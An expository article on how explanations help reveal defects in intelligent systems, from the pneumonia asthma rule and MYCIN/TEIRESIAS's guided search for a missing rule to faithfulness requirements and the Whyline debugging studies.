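# Using explanations to reveal defects in intelligent systems during debugging

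## What does it mean for an explanation to reveal a defect?

An explanation facility is the part of an intelligent system that produces accounts of the system's behaviour, either on request or automatically. Such systems include programs that reason with hand-written rules, models that learn from data, and language models that carry out long tasks. One of the oldest uses of explanations is debugging, because an account of how a system reached its answer can show a reader that something in the system is wrong, and sometimes where.

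*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from a mid-1990s project that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, but nobody could read the reasons for a prediction from their many numerical settings. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, one of which said that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's own account, adds that the team showed this rule to the doctors at a project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, yet they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where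 treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than average. A system that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care. High accuracy on test patients did not reveal this problem, because those patients had received the same special care.

### Defects and the stages of debugging

A defect (or bug, or fault) is a flaw in a system's rules, data, training, parameters or code that makes it behave in unintended ways, or would on some inputs. Whether something is a defect therefore depends on what the system is meant to do. Caruana told NCMJ, a medical journal, that the wrong things models learn from medical data are statistically true, and wrong only for the use someone wants to make of the model. According to slides by Caruana (2022), the original pneumonia model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients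 under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. So an explanation can reveal a defect only if the reader has some idea of what the system should be doing.

The three stages of debugging are noticing a defect, locating its cause, and repairing it. In the pneumonia project, the team could notice the defect by reading the rule, but they needed doctors to locate the cause because the rule didn't include intensive care. Repair was easy in the rule-based system, where the team could delete the rule. It was also easy in logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per patient characteristic, where they could set the asthma weight to zero or reverse its sign. They knew ways to repair the neural networks too, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this sort they contained.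 Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment.

People can notice a probable defect in a model without confirming its cause. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, it also assigned lower risk to people with chronic lung disease and to people with a history of chest pain. They again suspected that early or aggressive care was the reason, but left the question to further investigation.

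Researchers use "debugging" loosely across these stages, which makes their claims hard to compare. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) treats it as a synonym for diagnosis, and proposes judging explanations by whether they help someone fix a broken agent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses it to mean finding the internal origin of a bad output and correcting it, and contrasts this with ordinary evaluation, which only characterises the bad behaviour. A widely used definition from research on decision support, discussed below, covers only noticing a defect.

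### Kinds of defect

Expert systems are programs that reason from a knowledge base, an explicit store of rules and facts. Their typical defects are wrong rules, which may reach the wrong conclusion or apply too widely, and missing rules, which a case needs but nobody wrote. TEIRESIAS, a program from the 1970s, helped specialists find both kinds of defect.

Most current systems get their behaviour from training instead. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. If the examples are faulty, the model will be too, even when the training procedure works perfectly. Some examples may have wrong labels, and others may contain a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019),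 in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one in a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category such as "horse" or "car". A heatmap of the image regions that counted most towards "horse" highlighted a corner containing a source tag, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these pictures had overlooked the tags for years.

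A model can also have faulty parameters even when its data are sound, for instance because training stopped too early or someone accidentally overwrote part of the network. Cleaning the data will not fix such defects. Experimenters sometimes plant them so that they know the correct diagnosis in advance.

Inputs unlike the training data can also cause trouble. A model that reads scans from one hospital well may fail on scans from a different machine, and will usually still return an answer. The flaw is partly in the model and partly in the lack of input checks.

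Agents act in a sequence of steps, so a defect can also be a faulty step. A language-model agent, for example, carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. If it misreads a web page early on, the result may be wrong even though every later step is sensible given the misreading. The developer has to find the faulty step in the trace, the record of the steps the system took.

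These kinds overlap. The asthma pattern appeared as a rule in one system and as a weight in another, and in both it came from the data. Deleting the rule fixed that system's decisions about asthmatics but did not change the data, so another model trained on them could learn the same pattern.

### How debugging became a purpose of explanation

MYCIN was a 1970s expert system that diagnosed infectious diseases and recommended treatment. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, credit it with the first real explanation capability in an expert system. That capability began as a programmer's tool. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, recall that MYCIN asked its user questions about a patient, each because it was trying to apply some rule. To help with debugging, Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed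 the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At the project's weekly meetings, people saw that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. The team then attached English phrases to the clinical terms and functions used in rules, and the program built its translations from those phrases. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, these translations were the only explanations it could give.

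The same year, G. Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay that Buchanan and Shortliffe call a landmark. Gorry argued that for experts to improve a program directly, they must be able to see and correct the steps of a deduction and the facts it used. Showing one rule at a time did not meet that requirement, and MYCIN's developers spent much of the next two years working on better explanations.

In 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe listed five overlapping reasons for an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users both need to understand what is in the system. Debugging matters especially because people build knowledge bases a piece at a time. Education helps because users who learn something tend to return. Acceptance depends on convincing users and managers that the conclusions are reasonable. Persuasion has a moral side in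 medicine because physicians are responsible for what they do on a program's advice.

### What researchers studied instead

Debugging then became less prominent, at least in the literature about end users. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, searched four databases in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217. They grouped the purposes of explanation into nine by combining the 1984 list with a later one from research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, ranked the nine by their importance in the research, with debugging last.

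| Purpose | What the explanation should do | In the 1984 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Yes, as understanding |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | No |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | Yes, as acceptance |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Yes |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | No |
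| Education | Let users learn something from the system | Yes |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | No |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | No |
| Debugging | Let users identify that the system has defects | Yes |

None of the user studies that Nunes and Jannach analysed looked at debugging or scrutability. Of 190 papers that proposed a technique or described a tool, only 40 (about 21%) tested the explanations beyond a toy example. The taxonomy they went on to build no longer lists debugging as a purpose of explanation, and it includes detecting flaws only as a way to improve users' decisions.

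This low rank needs a large qualification, because the review covered explanations for end users and left out visualisations that help data scientists understand their own models, where one would expect most debugging to happen. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* and found nearly the opposite. Where organisations had put explanations to use, the most common readers were machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug the model. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eighteen named debugging as a goal, only two fewer than named trust. Both samples are small, and people who like explanations were probably more likely to take part, but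 both suggest that debugging is an ordinary use.

Few papers test whether it works, and the newer counts are no better than the old one. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11% included a user study. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) used keyword searches to cover a much broader pool and found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers. The percentages are far apart because the pools differ so much, and I would treat both as approximate.

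 On either count, most explanation methods reach print without a test on people.

### Correction, persuasion and trust

Scrutability resembles debugging, but information flows in the opposite direction, with the user telling the system that it is wrong. Jannach and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys a gift, which the recommender then counts as the shopper's own interest. An explanation of the form "Because you bought..." lets the shopper notice the mistake, and some shops let the shopper turn that reason off. This corrects one shopper's profile, but the system will keep treating everyone else's purchases as evidence of their taste until a developer changes it. Nunes and Jannach found only seven works that aimed for even this limited kind of correction.

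Persuasion conflicts more strongly with debugging, because a persuasive explanation succeeds when the user accepts the recommendation, whether it is good or bad. Jannach and colleagues describe an experiment in which 105 participants rated films from an explanation alone, then rated the same films again with full details and a trailer. Participants overrated films most when the explanation only reported how many other users had given high ratings. The two ratings nearly matched when the explanation was a tag cloud of the film's features. Some recommenders also compute their justifications separately from their recommendations, for instance from patterns in what customers buy together, so a justification can look sensible even when the selection procedure is broken.

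Trust is less simple, because sometimes it should fall. Lacave and Diez observe that without explanations, users could not reject wrong advice and would hesitate over right advice. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They showed 818 participants, mostly not experts, explanations of a loan model that favoured men. In the first set of surveys, people who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), which Kaufman and colleagues traced statistically to their seeing the bias. In follow-up experiments that changed one thing at a time, making the explanation more explicit raised understanding and perceived bias and lowered trust, while making the model fairer raised trust.

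Redesigning the display so that people perceived less bias also raised trust, although the model was as biased as before. Trust rose less than it did with a fairer model, but the result means that a rise in trust isn't evidence that the model has been repaired. The survey also asked people directly whether the model used discriminating factors, so we can learn little from it about who would have noticed the bias unprompted.

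Practitioners nonetheless use explanations both for debugging and to boost end users' trust, as *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) reports. The two aims are compatible as long as the model is sound. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates debugging, which covers checks before deployment and investigations after a failure, from "teaming", which covers explanations that collaborators use for coordination, trust or accountability. Lowering confidence is not a goal in itself either, because an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would produce many false alarms, in which people judge a sound system to be defective. Engineers may also err by trusting too much. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with news recommendation engineers, cites earlier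 evidence that data scientists often over-trust explanation tools.

### Answers on request and notices

MYCIN mostly gave explanations when users asked for them, but Buchanan and Shortliffe note that it sometimes provided information unprompted, such as its intermediate conclusions about the type of infection. Nunes and Jannach distinguish explanations that appear on request, always, or depending on the context. The choice matters for debugging because people ask for an explanation when an answer surprises them, so they don't question a wrong answer that looks plausible. An unprompted explanation can reach a user who suspects nothing, but some test has to trigger it, and developers can write tests only for problems they foresee.

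Changes in a model's inputs can also be a problem. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about twenty data scientists whose organisations did not yet use explanation tools, and several wanted an alert when incoming data drifted away from the training data. One organisation could already compute how far each input had drifted. It wanted to compare those figures with an explanation of which inputs influenced the model most, since a large drift in an input that the model barely uses may do no harm.

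## How did early expert systems help a specialist find a faulty or missing rule?

The specialists who supplied MYCIN's medical rules often knew nothing about programming, so they had to work on the knowledge base through a programmer. Randall Davis, a member of the MYCIN project, wrote a separate program, TEIRESIAS, to take over part of the programmer's role. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) treats explanation as the first half of this work, because specialists must find out which rules MYCIN has and how it used them before they can tell what to add or change. Its main example traces a wrong diagnosis to a single missing rule.

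### How MYCIN reasoned

The original MYCIN had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*. Each rule has a premise of one or more clauses and an action, which is usually a conclusion. The premise of RULE009, for example, has two clauses, which require the organism to be gram-negative (one of the two main results of a dye test called the gram stain) and a coccus (round). If both are true, the rule concludes that the organism is *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8.

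A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how strongly to believe a rule's conclusion if its premise is definitely true. It is not a probability. When several rules bear on the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the evidence for and against it. *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter from Davis's longer account of TEIRESIAS, gives the example of an organism that may be facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). One rule contributes 0.8 in favour and another 0.2 against, for a total of 0.6. An ordinary clause counts as true only if its total is above 0.2, so a true clause can fail because the evidence for it is weak.

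MYCIN applies its rules by backward chaining, working from a goal back to the facts that would settle it. If the goal is to identify an organism, MYCIN checks the clauses of the rules that can draw a conclusion about identity. If a clause mentions the organism's category (the broad group it belongs to) and MYCIN has no value for it yet, finding the category becomes a new goal, and MYCIN checks the rules about category. This continues down to facts that only the user can supply. MYCIN gathers all the evidence it can for each goal instead of stopping at the first rule that succeeds. The goals and rules form a tree, with the main goal at the top and the user's answers at the bottom.

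*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the history tree, a trace that MYCIN keeps of its reasoning. For each goal, the tree records any question MYCIN asked and the rules it tried. For each rule, it records whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which clause failed. In the paper's example, RULE009 failed at its first clause and RULE003 succeeded. The goal of finding the category sits below RULE003 because MYCIN needed the category to check that rule's premise.

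### WHY and HOW

When MYCIN asks a question, the user can type WHY instead of answering. In a dialogue that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays the rule it is trying to use, RULE037. Three of the rule's clauses already hold, since the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative. If the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, MYCIN will conclude with certainty 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. When the user types WHY again, MYCIN replies that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, using RULE003. Each WHY moves up the tree by one goal and displays the rule that connects the two goals.

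HOW moves down the reasoning tree. The user picks a numbered statement from an earlier explanation and asks how MYCIN established it. In the same dialogue, asking HOW about "facultative" leads to another rule, RULE027, and asking HOW about the gram stain leads to the user's own answer to question 11. If the user asks HOW about a goal that MYCIN is still working on, MYCIN lists the rules it has used so far, the rule it is using now, and those it will try later.

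Neither command would be much use without the trace. *Explanation* notes that even experienced programmers often cannot reconstruct what a program did earlier, because the program has since overwritten the relevant values. Davis therefore changed MYCIN's inference engine, the part that applies the rules, to record every attempt to use a rule. Because the trace recorded nothing finer, the basic explanations could not go below the use of a single rule.

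Long chains of rules made WHY tedious, so Davis added a way to take bigger steps. He measured the information in a rule as −log(CF), where CF is its certainty factor, so a rule with certainty 1 adds nothing and less certain rules add more. TEIRESIAS sets the total distance from the current question to the top of the tree at 10, so "WHY 4" covers about four-tenths of it in one answer. *Explanation* says that the measure has no formal justification and ignores what the user already knows. The chapter doesn't mention that, during debugging, a large step can easily pass over a faulty rule with certainty 1, because that rule adds no distance.

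WHY and HOW served ordinary users as well as developers. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) say in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that clear explanations also let an expert check the reasoning and perhaps find that the knowledge base needs additions. The TEIRESIAS session shows how that could happen.

### Tracing a wrong diagnosis

The case was patient 281, whose blood culture had grown an unidentified organism. In answer to MYCIN's questions, the expert reported that it was a gram-negative rod, that it grew both with and without oxygen, that the patient had not acquired it in hospital, and that it had probably entered the blood from the gastrointestinal tract. MYCIN listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS then prompted the expert to check the list. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that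 *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* were missing.

TEIRESIAS let the expert search for the problem alone, have the program guide the search, or leave the problem for later. In Davis's published version, the expert chose guidance. TEIRESIAS began with *Pseudomonas*, following a rule of thumb that a wrong answer is a better starting point than a missing one. According to *Explanation*, this rule of thumb came from experience on the project. A wrong answer often results from a defect that causes several problems, so fixing that defect may fix the others.

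The search then went backwards through the trace:

1. TEIRESIAS displayed RULE184, the only rule that had led to *Pseudomonas*. The expert said that the rule itself was correct but that its premise should have failed for this patient. Asked which clause should have been false, the expert picked the first, which says that the category of the organism is not known.
2. TEIRESIAS reported that MYCIN had reached no conclusion about the category. The expert said that it should have done, and that the right category was Enterobacteriaceae.
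3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have produced this category, RULE116 and RULE050, and marked the clause on which each had failed. RULE116 had failed because it applies only if the gram stain is unknown. RULE050 had failed because it applies only to infections acquired in hospital.
4. The expert said that both rules were correct and that neither should have succeeded for this patient. So there had to be a rule missing, and the expert confirmed this.

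TEIRESIAS could now prompt the specialist for a specific rule, one that would conclude that this organism's category is Enterobacteriaceae. Davis contrasts this with asking a specialist what knowledge a program should have about a patient. Much medical knowledge is informal, and the specialist may never have put the missing piece into words. Doing so is easier with a concrete mistake to look at, along with the facts of the case and the rules MYCIN used.

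The expert typed in a new rule, RULE383, and TEIRESIAS reran the consultation using the stored answers. The new results no longer included *Pseudomonas*, and both missing organisms appeared. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), another draft chapter from the same account, explains how one new rule corrected all three errors. Once MYCIN had a category, RULE184 failed. RULE084, which needs a category and had failed in the first run, succeeded and named *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

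| Rule | Premise | Conclusion | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE184 | Category unknown; gram-negative; rod; facultative | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | Succeeded | Failed |
| RULE050 | Rod; gram-negative; facultative; acquired in hospital | Enterobacteriaceae | Failed | Failed |
| RULE116 | Identity, stain and shape unknown; culture from spinal fluid; meningitis; patient about two months old or younger | Enterobacteriaceae | Failed | Failed |
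| RULE383 | Primary bacteraemia (a blood infection); culture from a normally sterile site; entry from the gastrointestinal tract | Enterobacteriaceae | Did not exist | Succeeded |
| RULE084 | Requires a category | *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* | Failed | Succeeded |

### Why the failed rules mattered

Every rule that led MYCIN to *Pseudomonas* was correct, including RULE184, which did what its author intended given that MYCIN had no category. In an explanation that listed only successful rules, the only sign of a problem would have been a "not known" clause. To learn why the category was unknown, the expert had to see the rules that could have supplied it and why each one failed.

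*Explanation* says that MYCIN's HOW explanations listed failed rules only when an expert was tracking down a defect, because the average user would rarely find them useful. This was reasonable for someone who wanted to check a recommendation quickly, since many rules do not contribute to any given conclusion. But it made the standard display poorly suited to revealing a missing rule, even though the history tree held the necessary information.

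Other users could get some of this information by asking why an expected conclusion did not appear. Scott and colleagues list several of these why-not questions that MYCIN could handle, such as why it had ruled out streptococcus for a particular organism. MYCIN answered by explaining what had prevented it from using the rules that would have led to that conclusion. *Explanation*, a page of University of Texas teaching material on later systems of this kind, describes a simple method, which is to find the rules that match the conclusion and report the first clause in each that fell below 0.2. However, the user has to name the missing conclusion, so someone who has never considered *Klebsiella* won't ask why MYCIN left it out.

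### Searching alone and with guidance

*Explanation* prints the same case with the expert searching alone. TEIRESIAS still prompted the expert to say what was wrong with the diagnosis and displayed RULE184, but the expert then took over and needed only three HOW commands. The first, applied to the clause about the unknown category, showed that no rule had succeeded in finding one and that RULE050 and RULE116 had failed. The expert used the other two commands on those rules, and for each rule TEIRESIAS separated the clauses that MYCIN had established from those it had not. The expert then chose to add a new rule rather than change an existing one.

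The guided search took eight questions to reach the same point, so it was no shorter, but the expert did not need to know where to look. At each step the expert had to either approve what MYCIN had done or say exactly what was wrong. TEIRESIAS also asked which category was correct before displaying any rules about category, so it could leave out rules that led to other categories. This made little difference with two rules, but it would matter for a topic with dozens.

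The questions were not specific to medicine. They came from an analysis of how MYCIN works, which *Knowledge Acquisition I* sets out. If MYCIN has a wrong value for some attribute, such as the category, then there are only four possible explanations among the rules that draw conclusions about it:

- A rule that succeeded has an error in its conclusion.
- A rule failed when it should have succeeded, because its premise is wrong or because MYCIN wrongly judged a clause to be false.
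- A rule succeeded when it should have failed, because its premise is wrong or because MYCIN wrongly judged a clause to be true.
- A rule is missing.

If a rule is wrong, the expert can edit it. If MYCIN misjudged a clause, the value behind that clause is wrong, and the same four possibilities apply one level down. That is how the search moved from *Pseudomonas* to the category. If the expert had said that RULE184 was correct and was right to succeed, TEIRESIAS would have assumed that MYCIN lacked a rule that would have offset RULE184 by giving evidence against *Pseudomonas*.

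If an expert rejected all four possibilities but still insisted that the answer was wrong, TEIRESIAS reported that it could not help and sent a note to a file that the programmers checked. Davis describes this as a last resort, for cases where the defect might lie in how MYCIN applies rules rather than in the rules themselves.

Davis sketches a scale of debugging tools. The simplest respond only to commands and work at the level of machine instructions. WHY and HOW also respond only to commands, but work at the level of goals and rules. Guided debugging leads the process and can trace an error to its source, as long as the expert answers its questions. The most advanced tools also work from an understanding of the subject matter, and can find and describe a defect on their own. TEIRESIAS did not reach that level because, although it could work out where a defect might be, only the expert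 could say whether a medical rule was right.

*Knowledge-Level Debugging*, from a later textbook on artificial intelligence, names this approach and defines it as finding errors in a knowledge base by considering only what its symbols mean and what is true in the world. An expert debugging at this level doesn't need to follow the program's reasoning procedure. The TEIRESIAS session comes close, although the expert needed a rough idea of backward chaining and certainty factors. Davis thought a brief explanation of each would be enough.

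### Checking the new rule

TEIRESIAS looked for some defects in a new rule by comparing it with a "rule model", a statistical description of the existing rules on the same topic. It built these models automatically and updated them whenever someone changed the knowledge base. *Knowledge Acquisition I* explains that a model lists the attributes that appear in the premises of at least 30% of the rules on its topic. The model also lists correlations, where at least 80% of the rules that mention one attribute also mention certain others. Davis chose these thresholds to match the judgement of three clinicians, who had each sorted 300 rules into groups of similar ones and disagreed substantially about only six.

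In the session, the expert's first version of RULE383 mentioned the type of infection and the site of the culture. TEIRESIAS reported that most rules about category that mention these two also mention the portal of entry, the route the organism took into the body. It offered to write a clause for the portal of entry, filling in "gastrointestinal tract" from the expert's earlier answer, and the expert accepted. TEIRESIAS then reported that such rules usually draw a conclusion about identity as well, but the expert declined to add one.

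The first suggestion referred to "most rules", but at most two of the model's six rules supported it. A model gives each pattern a strength, which is the sum of the certainty factors of the rules behind it. The pattern involving portal of entry had a strength of 1.23, and among the six rules, only RULE116 (0.33) and RULE095 (0.90) have certainty factors that add up to this.

The check also missed a larger gap. The same model records that most rules about category mention the gram stain and the organism's shape, and gives these patterns a strength of 3.83. RULE383 mentions neither, but TEIRESIAS did not flag the omission, probably because it made a suggestion only when a rule matched part of a correlation. A rule that mentioned only the stain would have matched half of the correlation between stain and shape, but RULE383 matched none of it.

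Davis acknowledges that the models do not distinguish meaningful patterns from accidental ones, and that using them assumes the existing rules are correct and a good guide to future ones. If the knowledge base is wrong or lopsided, the models will bias new rules in the same direction.

TEIRESIAS also tested whether the new rule could work for the current patient. *Knowledge Acquisition I* describes a variation in which the expert accidentally types that the culture site is *not* normally sterile. The program warns that this clause is sure to fail for this organism and offers a chance to change the rule.

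The expert could also use the rule models to look for missing rules without starting from a wrong diagnosis. When asked which topics needed more rules, TEIRESIAS listed those with the weakest models first. It reported, for example, that MYCIN had only two rules for concluding that an organism might be enterococcus. This method was easy but crude. Two rules may be all a topic needs, and TEIRESIAS skipped topics without a rule model, including any that had no rules.

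### Limits of the demonstration

The session is a demonstration rather than an experiment. Davis created the defect by deleting a rule and all references to it, and he picked a rule that would show many of the program's features at once. The expert in the printed session signs in as "Dr. Davis", so he seems to have been searching for a rule he had removed himself. The example shows that the program could do these things, but not how often a practising physician would find a real defect this way, how long it would take, or whether the physician would have done as well with a printed list of rules.

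Davis does not say which rule he deleted, but it was probably RULE037, the one in the WHY example above. Its premise exactly fits patient 281's organism, a gram-negative, facultative rod that the patient did not acquire in hospital. If MYCIN had still had that rule in that form, it would have found the category. RULE383, by contrast, does not check the organism's stain, shape or oxygen needs. It would therefore not help with a similar infection that entered through the urinary tract, and it would assign a gram-positive organism from the gut to the Enterobacteriaceae, which are gram-negative. The second run could not reveal either problem, because it tested the new rule on only one patient.

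Davis says he only briefly considered how a new rule affects the rest of the knowledge base. This effect is hard to assess, partly because certainty factors make it hard to define when two rules contradict each other. *Knowledge Acquisition I* does describe a human safeguard, in which each expert's changes went into a personal copy and the shared knowledge base changed only after the experts agreed.

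The method also depended on an expert who knew the right answer. The expert first had to say which organisms were wrong and which were missing, and later had to supply the correct category. TEIRESIAS could not independently check these answers, so it would have helped an expert who was mistaken about the diagnosis add a bad rule just as carefully. If two errors in the reasoning cancelled out, the final diagnosis would look right and the expert would have no reason to start a search. *Knowledge Acquisition I* acknowledges this and notes that an expert could interrupt the consultation earlier to inspect the reasoning.

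Finally, the system's knowledge has to be written as rules that the expert can read and judge one at a time. MYCIN did not fully meet this condition, because much of its procedure for choosing drugs was in complex LISP code, which *Explanation* describes as inaccessible to TEIRESIAS. Davis thought the approach would suit medicine and investment advice but not the low-level signal processing in speech or vision. He also expected it to work best late in a system's development, when a wrong answer may well come from one or two missing rules. Earlier on, whole areas of the subject are missing, and adding rules one at a time is a poor way to fill them.

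## What must an explanation contain to be useful for debugging?

TEIRESIAS could lead an expert to a missing rule because it displayed MYCIN's actual reasoning, included the rules that had failed, and put everything in terms a doctor could judge. Davis and others who built explanation facilities also proposed general requirements for such explanations, and five come up repeatedly. An explanation should describe what the system actually did, cover what did not happen, state the intended behaviour, use the right level of detail, and name something the reader can change. These are design claims supported mostly by arguments and worked examples, although tests of a debugging tool called the Whyline provide some early evidence.

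### Faithfulness before readability

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) list four functions of a good explanation, the first of which is to let people examine a program's reasoning when errors arise. That only works if the explanation describes the reasoning that took place. Davis therefore put accuracy first among his three design criteria, ahead of comprehensibility and "human engineering", such as speed and ease of use. *Explanation* describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. The temptation came mainly from the comprehensibility criterion, because MYCIN did some things for computational reasons that were hard to justify to a doctor.

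MYCIN asked certain standard questions about every new culture, whether or not a rule currently needed the answers. When a user typed WHY at the question about a culture's site, TEIRESIAS replied that the site is one of two standard attributes and named the conclusions it often helps with later. The user might have preferred a medical reason, but could tell from this reply that no particular line of reasoning had prompted the question.

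Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what the system computed, from its plausibility, or how reasonable it looks to a person. They argue that people's opinions of how good an explanation looks can't be used to test its faithfulness.

A plausible account of a faulty system tends to conceal the fault, because its author starts from the system's answer and looks for good reasons for it. If TEIRESIAS had justified *Pseudomonas* in patient 281 on the grounds that it is a gram-negative rod that can infect the blood, a doctor might well have accepted this, since it is true. But it would have hidden the clause about the unknown category, which led the expert to the missing rule. A faithful explanation of a faulty system should look wrong to someone who knows the subject, as the asthma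 rule did.

Plausible explanations can be useful as memory aids. Clancey mentions in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that medical students learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this account, but it still helps people remember the link. It would be a poor basis for checking a program's rule about glucose, because it would make the rule look sensible whatever the program did with it.

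### What did not happen

MYCIN could answer some why-not questions about its own rules. In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers applied the idea to ordinary programs with a tool for Alice, an environment for writing interactive 3D animations. They had earlier watched programmers use Alice without the tool. In those sessions, 68% of the programmers' questions were about why something had not happened, and half of all errors came from false assumptions made while debugging earlier errors.

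The Whyline records a program as it runs. When something goes wrong, the programmer presses a "why" button and picks a question from a menu that the tool builds from the program's code. The tool then works backwards through the recording to find the events and conditions that caused or prevented the behaviour, and shows them on a timeline linked to the code. It gives one of three kinds of answer: the programmer is mistaken about what happened, the event always or never happens (for instance because nothing calls the code), or a particular chain of events led to the result.

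An explanation can prevent a false alarm as well as reveal a defect. In one session, a programmer whom Ko and Myers call Ellen was building a Pac-Man game and expected her character to shrink when the ghost touched him. When he did not, she asked why, and the timeline showed that he had already eaten the big dot, after which the ghost stops chasing. The program was working correctly and Ellen had overlooked the dot, so the answer saved her from hunting for a bug that did not exist.

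Ko and Myers compared five programmers who had the Whyline with four from their earlier study who had built the same game without it. Everyone had 90 minutes to complete six parts of the game. The Whyline group completed 3.2 parts on average, about 40% more than the other group's 2.25. The Whyline group also diagnosed the six bugs that occurred identically in both groups 7.8 times faster on average. One of these bugs was an instruction to shrink the character to size 0, which Alice ignores. Diagnosing it took 38 seconds with the Whyline and 330 seconds without it.

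These effects are large, but they come from very few people. The two groups took part in separate studies, the six bugs happened to match, and the designers changed the tool after each session. There is also weak evidence that why-not questions in particular matter. The first prototype did not support them, and its only user decided that "this thing is useless" when he found he couldn't ask one.

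Ko and Myers later ran a better-controlled experiment on professional software, reported in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*. Twenty master's students in software engineering looked for the causes of two real bugs in ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. Ten used a new version of the Whyline. The other ten used the same interface with a conventional debugger, which pauses the program at chosen points. They had up to 30 minutes for each task.

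| Task | Solved with the Whyline | Solved with the conventional debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that did nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Find why a list omitted a class with the same name as another | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The Whyline group also finished the first task about twice as fast. However, the experiment gives little support to why-not questions, because participants hardly asked any. Nobody asked one about the checkbox, which is unsurprising because the complaint was about something that was present. The second bug was an omission, but the median number of why-not questions was still zero. Participants usually started from the name that did appear in the list and worked back to the code that built the list. Ko and Myers could not tell whether people avoided why-not questions, forgot about them or did not need them. Some answers took up to a minute to compute, which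 annoyed the people who asked. The experiment does support starting from the visible output and tracing its causes, instead of guessing which code to inspect.

Gilbert (1989) points out in *Explanation and dialogue* that why-not questions also have a logical difficulty. A conclusion that a system reaches usually has one explanation, the chain of deductions that led to it, but there are indefinitely many reasons why a system might fail to reach a conclusion. Most of them would seem irrelevant or contrived to the person asking, so the system needs a way to judge relevance. The Whyline limits the options by offering questions only about existing code, so users can't ask about a feature that no one wrote.

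### The intended behaviour

Whyline users who found the code behind the second ArgoUML bug still took a long time to understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers conclude that the tool helps people find the faulty method but does not explain why the method is faulty, probably because the tool has no information about what the program is supposed to do. Some people in the group without Whyline read the faulty method and dismissed it as unimportant.

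Clancey met the same problem in MYCIN while building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. One rule tells MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the knowledge base doesn't include this reason. A trace can show that MYCIN applied the rule, but a reader who doesn't know the reason cannot judge whether eight is the right age or when to make an exception. Clancey notes that a doctor who does know it may break the rule when the infection could kill the child.

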